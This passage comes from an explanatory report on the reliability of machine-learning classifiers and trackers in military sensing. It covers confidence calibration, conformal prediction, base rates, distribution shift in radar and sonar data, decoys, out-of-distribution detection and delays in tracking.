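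Calibration tests also need data from recordings that the network has not trained on. Soti and colleagues reached 99.1% accuracy on ShipsEar, another set of ship recordings, but could not rule out that clips from the same recording were in both the training and test sets. On DeepShip, where they kept the recordings separate, their best network had a macro F1 of 0.72. (Macro F1 is the average across classes of a score that accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Its maximum is 1.) If engineers measured calibration on clips that overlapped with the training data, confidence scores of 0.99 would look justified.

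In radar recognition, research on calibration is less mature than research on accuracy, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a problem for future work. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) measured calibration on a related task, mapping land cover from the optical and radar satellite images in the M3M-CR dataset. Three recent networks had confidence much closer to their accuracy than the other methods did, and the paper's own network was the most stable in cloudy scenes. That is encouraging, but calibration is much easier for land cover than for missiles, because every land-cover image supplies thousands of labelled pixels.

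### Temperature scaling

The most common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, the raw scores in the missile example become 3, 0.5 and 0, and the final score for "cruise missile" drops from 0.99 to 0.88. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest log-loss or ECE on labelled examples held back from training. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Mars Image Content Classification* (2021) notes.

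The method finds the single temperature that works best for the held-back examples, and the correction holds for new tracks only if they contain a similar mix of objects in similar conditions. One temperature also can't correct a network that is overconfident about drones and underconfident about airliners, because raising *T* improves the drone scores but makes the airliner scores worse. The Mars study, which classified images for NASA, also tried a variant with a separate correction for each class.

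Temperature scaling has a more basic limit when classes overlap, as a small drone and a large bird might at long range. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that some networks then stay miscalibrated even if engineers use the true probabilities to choose the best possible temperature. The proof covers networks with certain regular behaviour that researchers have observed in practice.

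Once the scores are reasonably calibrated, the software can leave low-scoring cases unlabelled. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) does this with hydrophone recordings of five ecotypes (distinct kinds) of killer whale. After temperature scaling, the system reports a call as "Unassigned" if its highest score is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using calls that human annotators had either assigned to an ecotype or been unable to assign. They avoided the common F1 score because most of those calls had an ecotype label, so F1 would have favoured accepting nearly every prediction. A naval classifier with an "unknown" label would face the same choice of how to set the threshold.

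### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single score, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers hold back 999 tracks whose identity they know. For each track, they subtract the score of the true label from one, so a large result means the classifier did badly. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.97, the software keeps every label that scores at least 0.03 on a new track. Scores of 0.60 for "cruise missile", 0.38 for "airliner" and 0.02 for "bird" would give the set {cruise missile, airliner}.

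If the new track comes from the same source as the other 999, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are ranked together. It is within the cutoff in 990 of those places, so the set will contain the true label at least 99% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce sets with more labels. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain that the method works with any technique for making predictions.

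The assumption about the source, called exchangeability, is that every ordering of the old and new tracks is equally likely. Independent samples from one unchanging population satisfy it, but an enemy who chooses when and how to attack does not supply such samples.

The same approach can put a range around a number. *Machine Learning in Acoustics* (2025) applies it to bearings from a simulated line of 20 sensors. The range widens when the signal is weaker relative to the noise, so an operator could tell a precise bearing from an imprecise one.

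Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all tracks, and *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) warns that this can lead to rare labels being practically ignored. If one track in 10,000 is hostile, the software could leave "hostile" out of every set and still be right 99.99% of the time. The remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each class, so that 99% of the sets for hostile tracks include "hostile". *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that this makes the sets significantly larger for the same amount of calibration data. Guaranteeing 99% coverage for a class also takes at least 99 examples of it, and a defender may well not have 99 recordings of a new enemy missile. With fewer, the software can meet the guarantee only by including that label in every set.

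Small calibration sets cause another problem. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that when engineers calibrate with 100 examples and aim for 90% coverage, a considerable share of the resulting predictors fall short of that target. By the standard formula, about 45% of them cover less than 90%, and about 5% cover less than 85%. A team could not tell from the guarantee whether its own predictor was one of them.

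### How the share of hostile tracks changes the meaning of an alarm

An operator who gets an alarm wants to know how likely the track is to be hostile. Even a well-calibrated score gives that probability only while hostile tracks are as common as they were in the calibration data. The table shows the results for one million tracks from a hypothetical classifier that catches 99% of hostile objects and clears 99% of harmless ones.

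| Share of tracks that are hostile | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. An alarm multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 99, because a hostile object is 99 times as likely as a harmless one to set it off. In the first row the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after an alarm they are still only about 1 to 101. The United States has over 45,000 flights a day, according to CSIS's *Why Are There So Many Unexplained Drones Flying Over the United States?*, so a classifier that clears 99% of them would still flag about 450 every day.

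No single threshold therefore suits both peacetime and a mass attack. Suppose the rule is to flag a track only if it is at least 90% likely to be hostile. Suppose also that the classifier's scores for hostile and harmless objects form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 99% figures above. If half of all tracks are hostile, the threshold that satisfies the rule flags 97% of hostile objects and 0.26% of harmless ones. If one track in 10,000 is hostile, the evidence for each alarm has to be about 10,000 times stronger, and the higher threshold flags only 45% of hostile objects.

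A defender facing 200 missiles would fail to flag about 110 of them if the peacetime threshold were still in place, but only about six with the wartime threshold. In peacetime, however, the wartime threshold would flag about 2,600 harmless objects for every 97 hostile ones. The right setting also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Somebody therefore has to estimate how common hostile tracks currently are, and the estimate can be far too high or far too low. The crews who shot down flights 655 and 752 were expecting an attack, which made them more likely to mistake an airliner for a hostile track.

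### Tower 22 and El Paso

The watch team at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, underestimated the threat. On 28 January 2024, a drone from an Iranian-backed militia killed three soldiers there and wounded more than 70 others. The next day, Associated Press' *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan* (2024) cited a preliminary report that the base might have mistaken the drone for a returning American one. In February, officials told The Washington Post that the attacking drone may have flown too low to be detected.

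The Army's investigation reached a different conclusion. According to a heavily redacted copy obtained by The Washington Post (2025), the radar picked up an unknown object about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team was following the American drone with its camera as the drone landed, and nobody assessed the new track. Team members told investigators they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They described two objects they had taken for birds or considered too far away to matter. The base's radars did not classify objects, so the team had to.

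By this account, nobody tried to identify the drone, so nobody mistook it for a friendly one. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a report that militias were discussing an attack on US forces in the area. On most nights an unknown track would probably have been a bird, but after that report it deserved a closer look. A classifier with a suitable threshold might have drawn attention to it. The base had no weapons that could shoot down a drone, because commanders had denied its request for them, but a warning would have given people time to take cover.

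The opposite error seems to have occurred near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection fire a laser at a suspected drug-cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a party balloon. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* describes similar reports by CBS News and The New York Times. The Trump administration publicly blamed a cartel drone. NPR's official said the laser brought the object down, but Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it hit nothing. The balloon story is plausible, but it rests on anonymous officials.

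A second case, about two weeks later, is better documented. The military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, southeast of El Paso. The agencies involved confirmed the firing in a joint statement and called the aircraft "seemingly threatening" (quoted in Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*). According to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*, the border agency had not told the Pentagon its drone would be there.

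It is unclear whether a learned classifier played any part in either firing. The crews had reason to expect drones. Associated Press' *What to know about the counter drone technology* reports that US officials counted more than 27,000 within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. That is about 150 a day, so "drone" was a reasonable first guess for a small, slow object. A better classifier might have recognized the balloon, but at Fort Hancock "drone" was the correct label, and the crew needed to know whose drone it was.

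## When conditions differ from the training data

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had first worked on one sensor's slanting view of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost overhead. The program was correct about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data for the errors.

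The published account does not give the number of test images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the effect of each change cannot be separated. The test is five years old, but newer networks have failed just as badly in experiments that changed one condition at a time.

### Three kinds of change

Distribution shift takes three main forms, all of which can affect a hydrophone on the seabed. Familiar objects can look or sound different (covariate shift), some classes can become more or less common (prior shift), and objects can appear that were not in the training data (semantic shift).

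*When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan, 2026) analysed 908,072 recordings of about 11 minutes each from 20 stations off Atlantic Canada. It counted a ship as present if one broadcast its position from within 50 kilometres during the recording. The recordings cover two seasons, and 17 of the 18 stations that operated in both switched to a different model of hydrophone in between. A classifier using five simple measurements of the sound could tell the two hydrophone models apart with 74% to 86% accuracy, although the change of season probably helped.

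The researchers trained a ship detector on the same five measurements. They scored it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random recording with a ship above a random one without. The AUC was 0.66 when they drew training and test recordings at random from all the stations, 0.61 on stations left out of training, and 0.60 when they trained on one season and tested on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the detector was weak even in the first test, perhaps because many ships 50 kilometres away are inaudible.

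The share of recordings with a ship nearby ranged from 0.49% to 99.8%, depending on the station and season. At one station it fell from 4.5% to 0.5% between seasons. Software can correct for a prior shift if somebody knows the new share and each class still sounds the same. It converts the model's score to odds and multiplies them by

(odds of a ship at the new place) / (odds of a ship in the training data).

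Suppose half the training recordings contained a ship, and the model gives a new recording a well-calibrated score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. In the quietest deployment, the odds that any given recording contains a ship are about 1 to 203, so the corrected probability is 2%. In the busiest, those odds are 499 to 1, which raises the corrected probability to 99.95%.

No such formula exists for a new kind of object. A submerged submarine doesn't broadcast its position, so this labelling method would label its noise "no ship", and a detector trained on those labels would learn to ignore it. A new type of missile causes a similar problem for a radar classifier. "Cruise missile" may still be the right label, but the missile may fly or reflect radar differently from any in the training data.

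### Radar images from new angles and places

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. The image of a vehicle changes with the viewing angle because its shadow changes length and different parts reflect strongly.

Shaya measured the effect of angle alone, using the radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types described earlier. He trained networks on images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others, always with the same number of training images. Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, average accuracy was 57%. It was 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Random guessing would give 2.5%. A change of angle can therefore cause a drop as large as the one Simpson described, although the two tasks differ.

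Changing the location hurt performance even more. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles on sandstone or bare soil, then tested them on images from a factory area, a town and woodland. He trained one network on whole images, one on images with the vehicle blanked out, and one on images with everything outside a square around the vehicle blanked out.

| What the network received | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
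|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The first column comes from images that Shaya held back from training. On these, the network given only the background still identified three quarters of the vehicles correctly. On new scenes, the network did better without the background. But the vehicle-only network still mislabelled 69% of the images, so the background explains only part of the drop. The square also included some ground, because it was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle covered about 45.

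Pretraining on radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the 99.1% accuracy of Shaya's main network on whole images from MSTAR, the older set of military vehicle images. With the vehicle removed, it was still right 79% of the time, compared with 73% for the main network, so it was better at using the background. On whole images of new scenes, its accuracy was 16.8%.

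Much of the published research could have this flaw. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the 40-vehicle dataset, reports that more than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR, a 1990s dataset of vehicles on grass. A score of 99% on MSTAR is weak evidence that a network would work over a port or a city.

### Ship noise and repeated ships

Test scores for networks that recognize types of ship by their noise are often too high for a related reason. Researchers typically split their recordings, or short clips cut from them, at random into training and test sets. The same ship can then appear in both sets, a problem called data leakage, and a network can score well by memorizing that ship's sound instead of learning what ships of one type, such as tankers, have in common.

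In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing data into training and test sets, using three datasets from the same Canadian hydrophone network. They trained the same type of neural network with the data divided at random and again with all recordings of each ship kept in one set.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy with ships in both sets | Accuracy with ships kept apart |
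|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 4 | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 5 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip | 5 | 82.6% | 66.5% |

The drop is largest for VTUAD, probably because that version of the dataset contains only 93 ships, five of them tankers. Leakage can also make the wrong network look best. On UniqueShip, with one way of processing the sound, a network design called ViT beat a rival by five percentage points when the same ships appeared in both sets, but it had no lead when the researchers kept the ships in each set separate.

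These results cast doubt on the highest published scores. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a network trained on human speech and reached 99.3% on DeepShip. They split five-second clips into training, validation and test sets but do not mention keeping all of a ship's clips in the same set, so the result is not comparable with the 58.8% above.

In a harder test, Huang and colleagues trained on DeepShip and tested on passenger ships from ShipsEar, a Spanish dataset. Three conventional networks labelled 59% to 68% of the five-second clips correctly, and the speech network labelled 80% correctly. Given whole recordings, the speech network labelled 29 out of 30 correctly. These results suggest that training on speech helps, but all the test recordings were of passenger ships, so a program that labelled everything "passenger" would have scored 100%.

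A hydrophone in service will mostly pick up ships that were not in its model's training data. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) splits the DeepShip dataset by date, with recordings up to November 2017 for training and later ones for testing. Almost 60% of the test samples came from new ships.

Keeping track of ships' names is not always enough to prevent leakage. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) tested whether software could recognize an individual ship when it passed again. Some recordings in the public IARA collection were of the same passage but had different numbers. Merging them lowered the rate at which the software's top match was correct by 16 to 21 percentage points.

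### Scarce and simulated training data

When a driverless car's neural network fails in new conditions, engineers can record more driving. Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get. Missile attacks are also rare, and governments often keep the recordings secret.

Tests supply few examples. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which protects the United States against long-range missiles, has made only 20 intercept attempts in tests since 1999, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Each test costs $200 million to $300 million. A network for recognizing targets needs thousands of labelled examples, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026). Real measurements also cannot cover every combination of target, surroundings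 and radar settings. The US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2023) says it uses simulated data and scale models because there are so many possible conditions.

Simulators also omit some real-world effects. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* describes a trade-off between speed and realism. Fast radar simulators neglect complex electromagnetic effects, so their images differ from real ones. Slower simulators are more faithful, but they can't produce enough images to cover the variety of real measurements. The echoes and noise of a real sea are similarly hard to reproduce, and *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026) treats the gap between simulated signals and sea trials as a separate type of shift.

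In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, most of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles and tested them on real MSTAR images of the same vehicles. Although others had carefully matched the simulated images to the real ones, accuracy was only 11% to 26%, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the training images, accuracy rose to between 73% and 92%. They suggest that the noise made the networks less sensitive to the background and to individual pixels.

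This simple change brought a large improvement, but the team needed real images to find the right amount of noise. Networks that differed only in their random starting values ranged from 73% to 92%, and without real images engineers could not have told the good ones from the poor ones.

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 88% accuracy on real MSTAR images for a model trained on the combined output of two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways. MSTAR is a favourable case because its vehicles are well known, but a defender simulating a foreign missile may have to guess its exact shape and materials.

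### Deception as a shift chosen by an opponent

An opponent, unlike the seasons, can change the data on purpose to cause mistakes. Suppose that in trials a classifier mislabels only the 1% of missiles that follow one unusual type of flight path. It will continue to miss about one in a hundred if missiles take that path only by chance, but it will miss all of them if an opponent discovers the weakness and uses the path every time. Average accuracy in trials therefore does not guarantee any minimum accuracy in an attack.

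The best-documented example is telling warheads from decoys in space. After a long-range missile's engines burn out, its warhead coasts above the atmosphere for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the last rocket stage, debris and possibly decoys. The American Physical Society explains that light and heavy objects follow the same path there because there is no air to slow the light ones. Defenders therefore cannot identify the warhead by its trajectory and have to rely on how each object appears to radar and infrared sensors.

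The interceptor's own infrared sensor detects the objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. The interceptor's computer compares the objects with stored information about how the warhead should look. An attacker can build decoys that resemble the warhead, or alter the appearance of the warhead itself, and the defender is unlikely to know the details in advance. The attacker can also choose the number of decoys, and so cause all three kinds of shift at once.

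Past flight tests offer little data on this problem. According to the society's report, no test of the midcourse system had included complex countermeasures as of 2021. When tests included decoys, they were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. A learned model trained on those flights could identify every target by brightness alone, just as Shaya's network could use the ground around a vehicle. It might then fail against decoys as bright as the warhead. It is not public whether a learned model does any of this sorting today.

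The society's study group concludes that the midcourse system cannot be expected to work reliably against more than the simplest attacks over the next 15 years. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, and found that the system had demonstrated it could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Neither credits the system with handling sophisticated decoys. The decoy problem is specific to space, because air resistance separates light decoys from warheads inside the atmosphere, where Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome intercept.

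Opponents can also interfere with the signals. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, describe recognizing targets under deliberate radar jamming as a significant challenge. Their method gives the network advance information about how the jamming distorts the echo, but a defender facing a new jammer might not have that information. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that deliberately altered images can get high confidence scores even if they show something absent from the model's training data, so a rule that acts only on high scores would not stop them.

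### Broader training data

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied data, which helps more than adding volume. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one.

These gains are slow, however. The best network was 66.5% accurate on new ships after training and testing on a set of 3,175 vessels. If each doubling of the number of ships continued to add 2.5 points, reaching 90% would take more than two million ships, many times the world's merchant fleet. Most of the improvement would have to come from better networks or sensors.

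Added variety in the training data also has to be relevant to the test conditions. In Shaya's tests, networks trained at one angle averaged 58% accuracy on images taken 15 degrees away, and networks trained at three angles averaged 56%. All the networks trained on the same total number of images, so each extra angle left fewer images from the angle closest to the test. Training at 30 degrees alone gave 71% accuracy at 45 degrees, but replacing half of those images with ones taken at 15 degrees reduced accuracy to 64%. The extra angles might have helped if there had been much more data at every angle.

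Another option is to give the model information about the conditions. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) studies range profiles, which show how strongly each part of a target reflects along the radar's line of sight. On three datasets, classifiers that received an estimate of the target's viewing angle performed better than those that did not. An air defence network could often estimate this angle from the target's track. The extra information would not help with a new type of missile, though, because the training data would still contain no examples of it.

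### Detecting unfamiliar data

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that seem unlike the training data, so that the system can withhold a label or ask a person. The simplest version is a score threshold like the one in the killer-whale system. Another version takes the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer and flags the input if that list is too far from the lists for all the training examples.

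Rainey and colleagues tested the distance method on four of their networks, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary data. The detector worked on data unrelated to the task, flagging every photograph of a small object and every image of pure noise. But it predicted the networks' mistakes poorly. It flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without added noise, which the networks labelled accurately, but only 16% to 32% of the real radar images, on which they did worse. On real images taken from a steeper angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate of the four.

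*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a reason for such errors. These detectors check whether an input produces unusual numbers inside the network or a low-confidence score, and an unfamiliar object may produce neither. The network learned only the features that separate its known classes during training. If a new missile differs from the old ones in some other feature, the network may have discarded that information before the detector could use it.

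Unfamiliar objects are hardest to flag when they resemble known classes. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024), a detector on a standard network accepted 64% of unfamiliar aircraft types as known when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar aircraft. An improved training method reduced this to 53%. By contrast, a score-based detector for cars accepted an average of 18% of unrelated images.

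A classifier can be more likely to mistake an unknown object for a known one when its confidence is high. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a classifier on CUB, a set of bird photographs. The classifier accepted 16% of all unknown birds as known species, but 44% of the unknown birds it scored at 0.9 or above. A weapon system would be most likely to act on scores this high without review.

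The aircraft and bird results come from photographs, so the miss rates for radar or infrared data could be higher or lower. The task is similar, however, because a new missile will probably look much like older ones. A detector with a 53% miss rate would mistake about 53 of every 100 missiles of a new type for something familiar. If it accepted 95% of familiar objects, it would also flag the other 5%, or about 2,250 US flights a day.

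Testing a detector on some unknown objects does not show how well it will detect others. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) trained networks on five MSTAR vehicles and treated other vehicles as unknown. How well the scores separated known from unknown vehicles depended on which unknown vehicles were used. Engineers could therefore test a detector on every foreign missile they have data for and still not know its miss rate for a missile they have no data for.

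Some shifts are easier to catch without a detector of this kind. A radar's viewing angle is known, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the training angles for each candidate vehicle and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Similar checks could cover season, sensor model and sea state. These checks are easy to run and don't rely on the model's confidence score, which can be too high, but they only cover conditions that someone thought to record.

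### Retraining or switching to a simpler method

Retraining a model in service requires new, correctly labelled examples. Sonar operators can label an unfamiliar sound and update a model within minutes, as the US Navy did off Hawaii in 2026. With a new missile, engineers might not know what they had recorded until someone examined the wreckage, too late for the first attack. An opponent who expected the retraining could also try to influence the new training data.

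New data may also help only with the objects it contains. When Tyagi retrained his network on recordings from a second group of hydrophones, it got better at recognizing the ships in those recordings but not other ships. He attributes this to the fact that too few ships were recorded on several separate occasions.

Another fallback is a simpler method that depends less on training data. Tyagi compared his network with a program that matches the steady tones of a ship's machinery. In 96 searches of a collection of 40 ships, the network's first choice was right 25% of the time and the tone-matching program's 26%. The network ranked the remaining candidates somewhat better. Combining their scores raised the share of correct first choices to 35%, although the evidence for this gain is not strong with so few searches.

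Spadon and colleagues also tried a simpler model, logistic regression, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the measurements. Its AUC fell by 0.01 on new stations, compared with 0.05 for two more complex models. But it had started lower, and all three ended between 0.61 and 0.63. The simple model's test score better predicted its performance elsewhere, but switching to it after a shift would not have improved detection.

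Switching also requires the system to detect the shift, and the detectors above often miss the most dangerous shifts. Running both methods all the time and alerting a person when they disagree may be better. Tyagi's two methods produced only moderately correlated scores for how strongly each ship matched its earlier recordings, so one could sometimes catch the other's mistakes. If both methods classified a new missile as an airliner, the system would still not alert anyone.

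## Delay: acting on old data

By the time a network displays a target's position, the target has moved. Software can predict where it has gone, but the prediction depends on assumptions about how the target moves and how old the data is.

### A time budget

*Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026) divides the delay in getting information from an imaging satellite into four parts: sending the request up, relaying it between satellites, processing on board and sending the answer down. A weapon network has more steps, and the delay budget below covers them from a low-orbit infrared satellite to a launcher on the ground.

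| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera collects enough frames to pick out a moving target | 1.0 | Illustrative |
| Learned model on the satellite detects it | 0.2 | Measured on a drone's computer |
| Relays carry the detection to the ground | 0.1 | Illustrative, above published civil figures |
| Software fuses it with another satellite's view | 0.5 | Illustrative |
| Learned model classifies the track | 0.2 | Assumed equal to detection |
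| *Age of the data at this point* | *2.0* | |
| Person or software decides to fire | 5.0 | Illustrative |
| Launcher receives the order and fires | 3.0 | Illustrative |
| *Total* | *10.0* | |

The detection time comes from *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), in which a neural network took 0.18 to 0.21 seconds per image to work out a drone's position from one camera. For relays, *From Cell Towers to Satellites* (2025) puts a phone signal's round trip through one low-orbit satellite at under 4 milliseconds, but at more than 30 if it passes through a ground station. For the much higher geostationary orbit, *Getting on Track* (Dahlgren, 2023) gives a signal delay of up to 220 milliseconds, roughly the time light takes to get there and back.

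The last two steps delay the shot but don't make the data older, because new detections keep arriving while someone decides. At launch, the newest position is about two seconds old. But the interceptor leaves eight seconds later than it could have, and in that time a target flying at 2 kilometres a second covers another 16 kilometres.

Waiting for the target to reveal its course can take much longer than any of this. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk at an American Physical Society meeting, estimated that even an automatic system could not fire at a solid-fuel missile until 45 seconds after its engine ignites. The system would usually need another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack path. Faster processors would hardly shorten that wait. Commanders can shorten it by accepting more mistakes, and Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic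 Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, finds that US doctrine for regional missile warning accepts possible false warnings to gain time. A false track could have worse consequences than a false warning that sends people to shelter, because it could lead to a missile being fired.

### Predicting where the target is now

A target moving at 2 kilometres a second travels 4 kilometres in two seconds, so a two-second-old position is off by that distance. If the target flies straight, the software can remove most of that error by multiplying the estimated velocity by the age of the data and adding the result to the old position. A velocity error of 20 metres a second would still leave the prediction 40 metres off.

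An unexpected turn does more damage. For a sideways acceleration *a* that begins just after the last measurement, the error after *t* seconds is about

½*at*².

A 5 g turn is an acceleration of 49 metres per second squared, so the error is 98 metres after two seconds and 2,450 metres after ten. Because the error grows with the square of the delay, saving a second removes more error when the data is older. Cutting the delay from ten seconds to nine removes 465 metres of error, while cutting it from two to one removes 74.

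The tolerable error depends on the interceptor. Engineers call a track "fire-control quality" if its position and timing are accurate enough to calculate an intercept. Dahlgren notes that less accurate tracks require a more expensive interceptor, with a better seeker or more ability to manoeuvre.

Prediction also requires accurate time stamps. If the recorded time is wrong by a tenth of a second, this target's predicted position is 200 metres off even when it flies straight.

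Undersea data is late before any processing begins, because sound takes about 33 seconds to travel 50 kilometres through water. That is too slow for following a missile, as described earlier, but it hardly matters for locating a submarine. A submarine moving at 5 metres a second covers only 170 metres in that time, which changes its bearing by at most 0.2 degrees.

A single hydrophone also can't establish when a sound began unless the distance to the source is known. The sound of a launch takes 20 seconds to arrive from 30 kilometres away and 47 seconds from 70. To match the sound with a satellite's detection of the launch, the software could use the launch position estimated from the satellite data to calculate when the sound should arrive, then check the hydrophone data from around that time.

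### Data that arrives out of order

Suppose a ship's radar measures a target at 11 seconds past noon and the result reaches the tracker almost immediately. A satellite's measurement from 10 seconds past noon then arrives at 12 seconds past. If the tracker treats the satellite's measurement as current, it pulls the track back towards a position that is now 4 kilometres behind the target.

The simplest way to handle late measurements is to discard them, and this often loses little accuracy. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the missile's position had a variance of 20 square metres after each radar update. If a second sensor, as accurate as the radar, supplies a measurement one scan late, using it correctly reduces the variance only to 19.6, because the missile may have changed speed since the measurement was taken.

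*Efficient delay-tolerant particle filtering* (2010) describes trackers that estimate how useful a late measurement would be and discard it if the estimate falls below a threshold. It warns that these estimates are rules of thumb and can miss a measurement's real value. Automatic discarding could lose useful data from a satellite that always reports later than the local radar. At long range the radar may have a sideways error of 500 metres, so a satellite measurement accurate to 50 metres in that direction is still valuable two seconds later if the target has flown straight.

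A buffer avoids the problem by holding all the data for a fixed time and sorting it before the tracker uses it. But a two-second buffer makes even the fastest sensor's data two seconds old.

Another method is to rerun the filter from an earlier point. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes software that stores the measurements and a snapshot of every track after each update. When a late measurement arrives, the software returns to the last snapshot that predates it and processes everything since then in the right order. The result is the same as if the data had arrived on time, but rerunning the filter takes more computation. With ten updates a second, a measurement two seconds late means repeating about 20 updates, and an attack with hundreds of targets could produce many such measurements at once.

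Retrospective adjustment, or retrodiction, avoids the full rerun. The software calculates where the target probably was at the time of the late measurement, compares that position with the measured one, and applies part of the difference to the current estimate. In the Kalman example, a late measurement 20 metres from the calculated position would move the current estimate by about 2 metres, whereas the radar's on-time measurement moved it by 16 metres.

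The method takes little computation for a Kalman filter. But a particle filter represents the target's possible positions with many sample points, and *Efficient delay-tolerant particle filtering* notes that running one backwards can take as much computation as rerunning it. *Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (2021) extends retrospective adjustment to many targets and lets late data add a track for an object that was missing from the picture.

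Trackers have limited storage whichever method they use. According to *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023), trackers in practice process late measurements up to a maximum delay and ignore anything older. The paper offers a way to choose that maximum by measuring how quickly old data stops affecting the current estimate.

### Coasting tracks

If no new measurements arrive, the tracker keeps moving the track along its predicted course, which engineers call coasting. Its uncertainty should grow at each step. *To Compute or not to Compute?* (2022) gives the standard formula for the covariance *P*:

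new *P* = *APA*ᵀ + *W*.

The matrix *A* describes how the target moves in one step, so uncertainty about velocity becomes uncertainty about position. *W* is the extra variance for possible manoeuvres. Suppose a track has a standard deviation of 50 metres in position and 20 metres a second in velocity, and *W* is close to zero because the engineers expected steady flight. After ten seconds of coasting, the standard deviation in position is

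√(50² + (20 × 10)²) ≈ 206 metres.

If the target made a 5 g turn, it is 2,450 metres, or 12 standard deviations, from its predicted position. It would have left a gate of three standard deviations after a little over three seconds, which can lead to the duplicate tracks described earlier.

Operators may mistake a coasting track for a live one, because its symbol keeps moving smoothly across the display at the last estimated speed even though no sensor has measured that position. Designers can prevent this by showing the time since the last detection and drawing the growing region of uncertainty. Labels need their own time stamps, because a track with a fresh position may still carry a classification from an older image, or a stale IFF reply like those that USS Gettysburg's crew reported.

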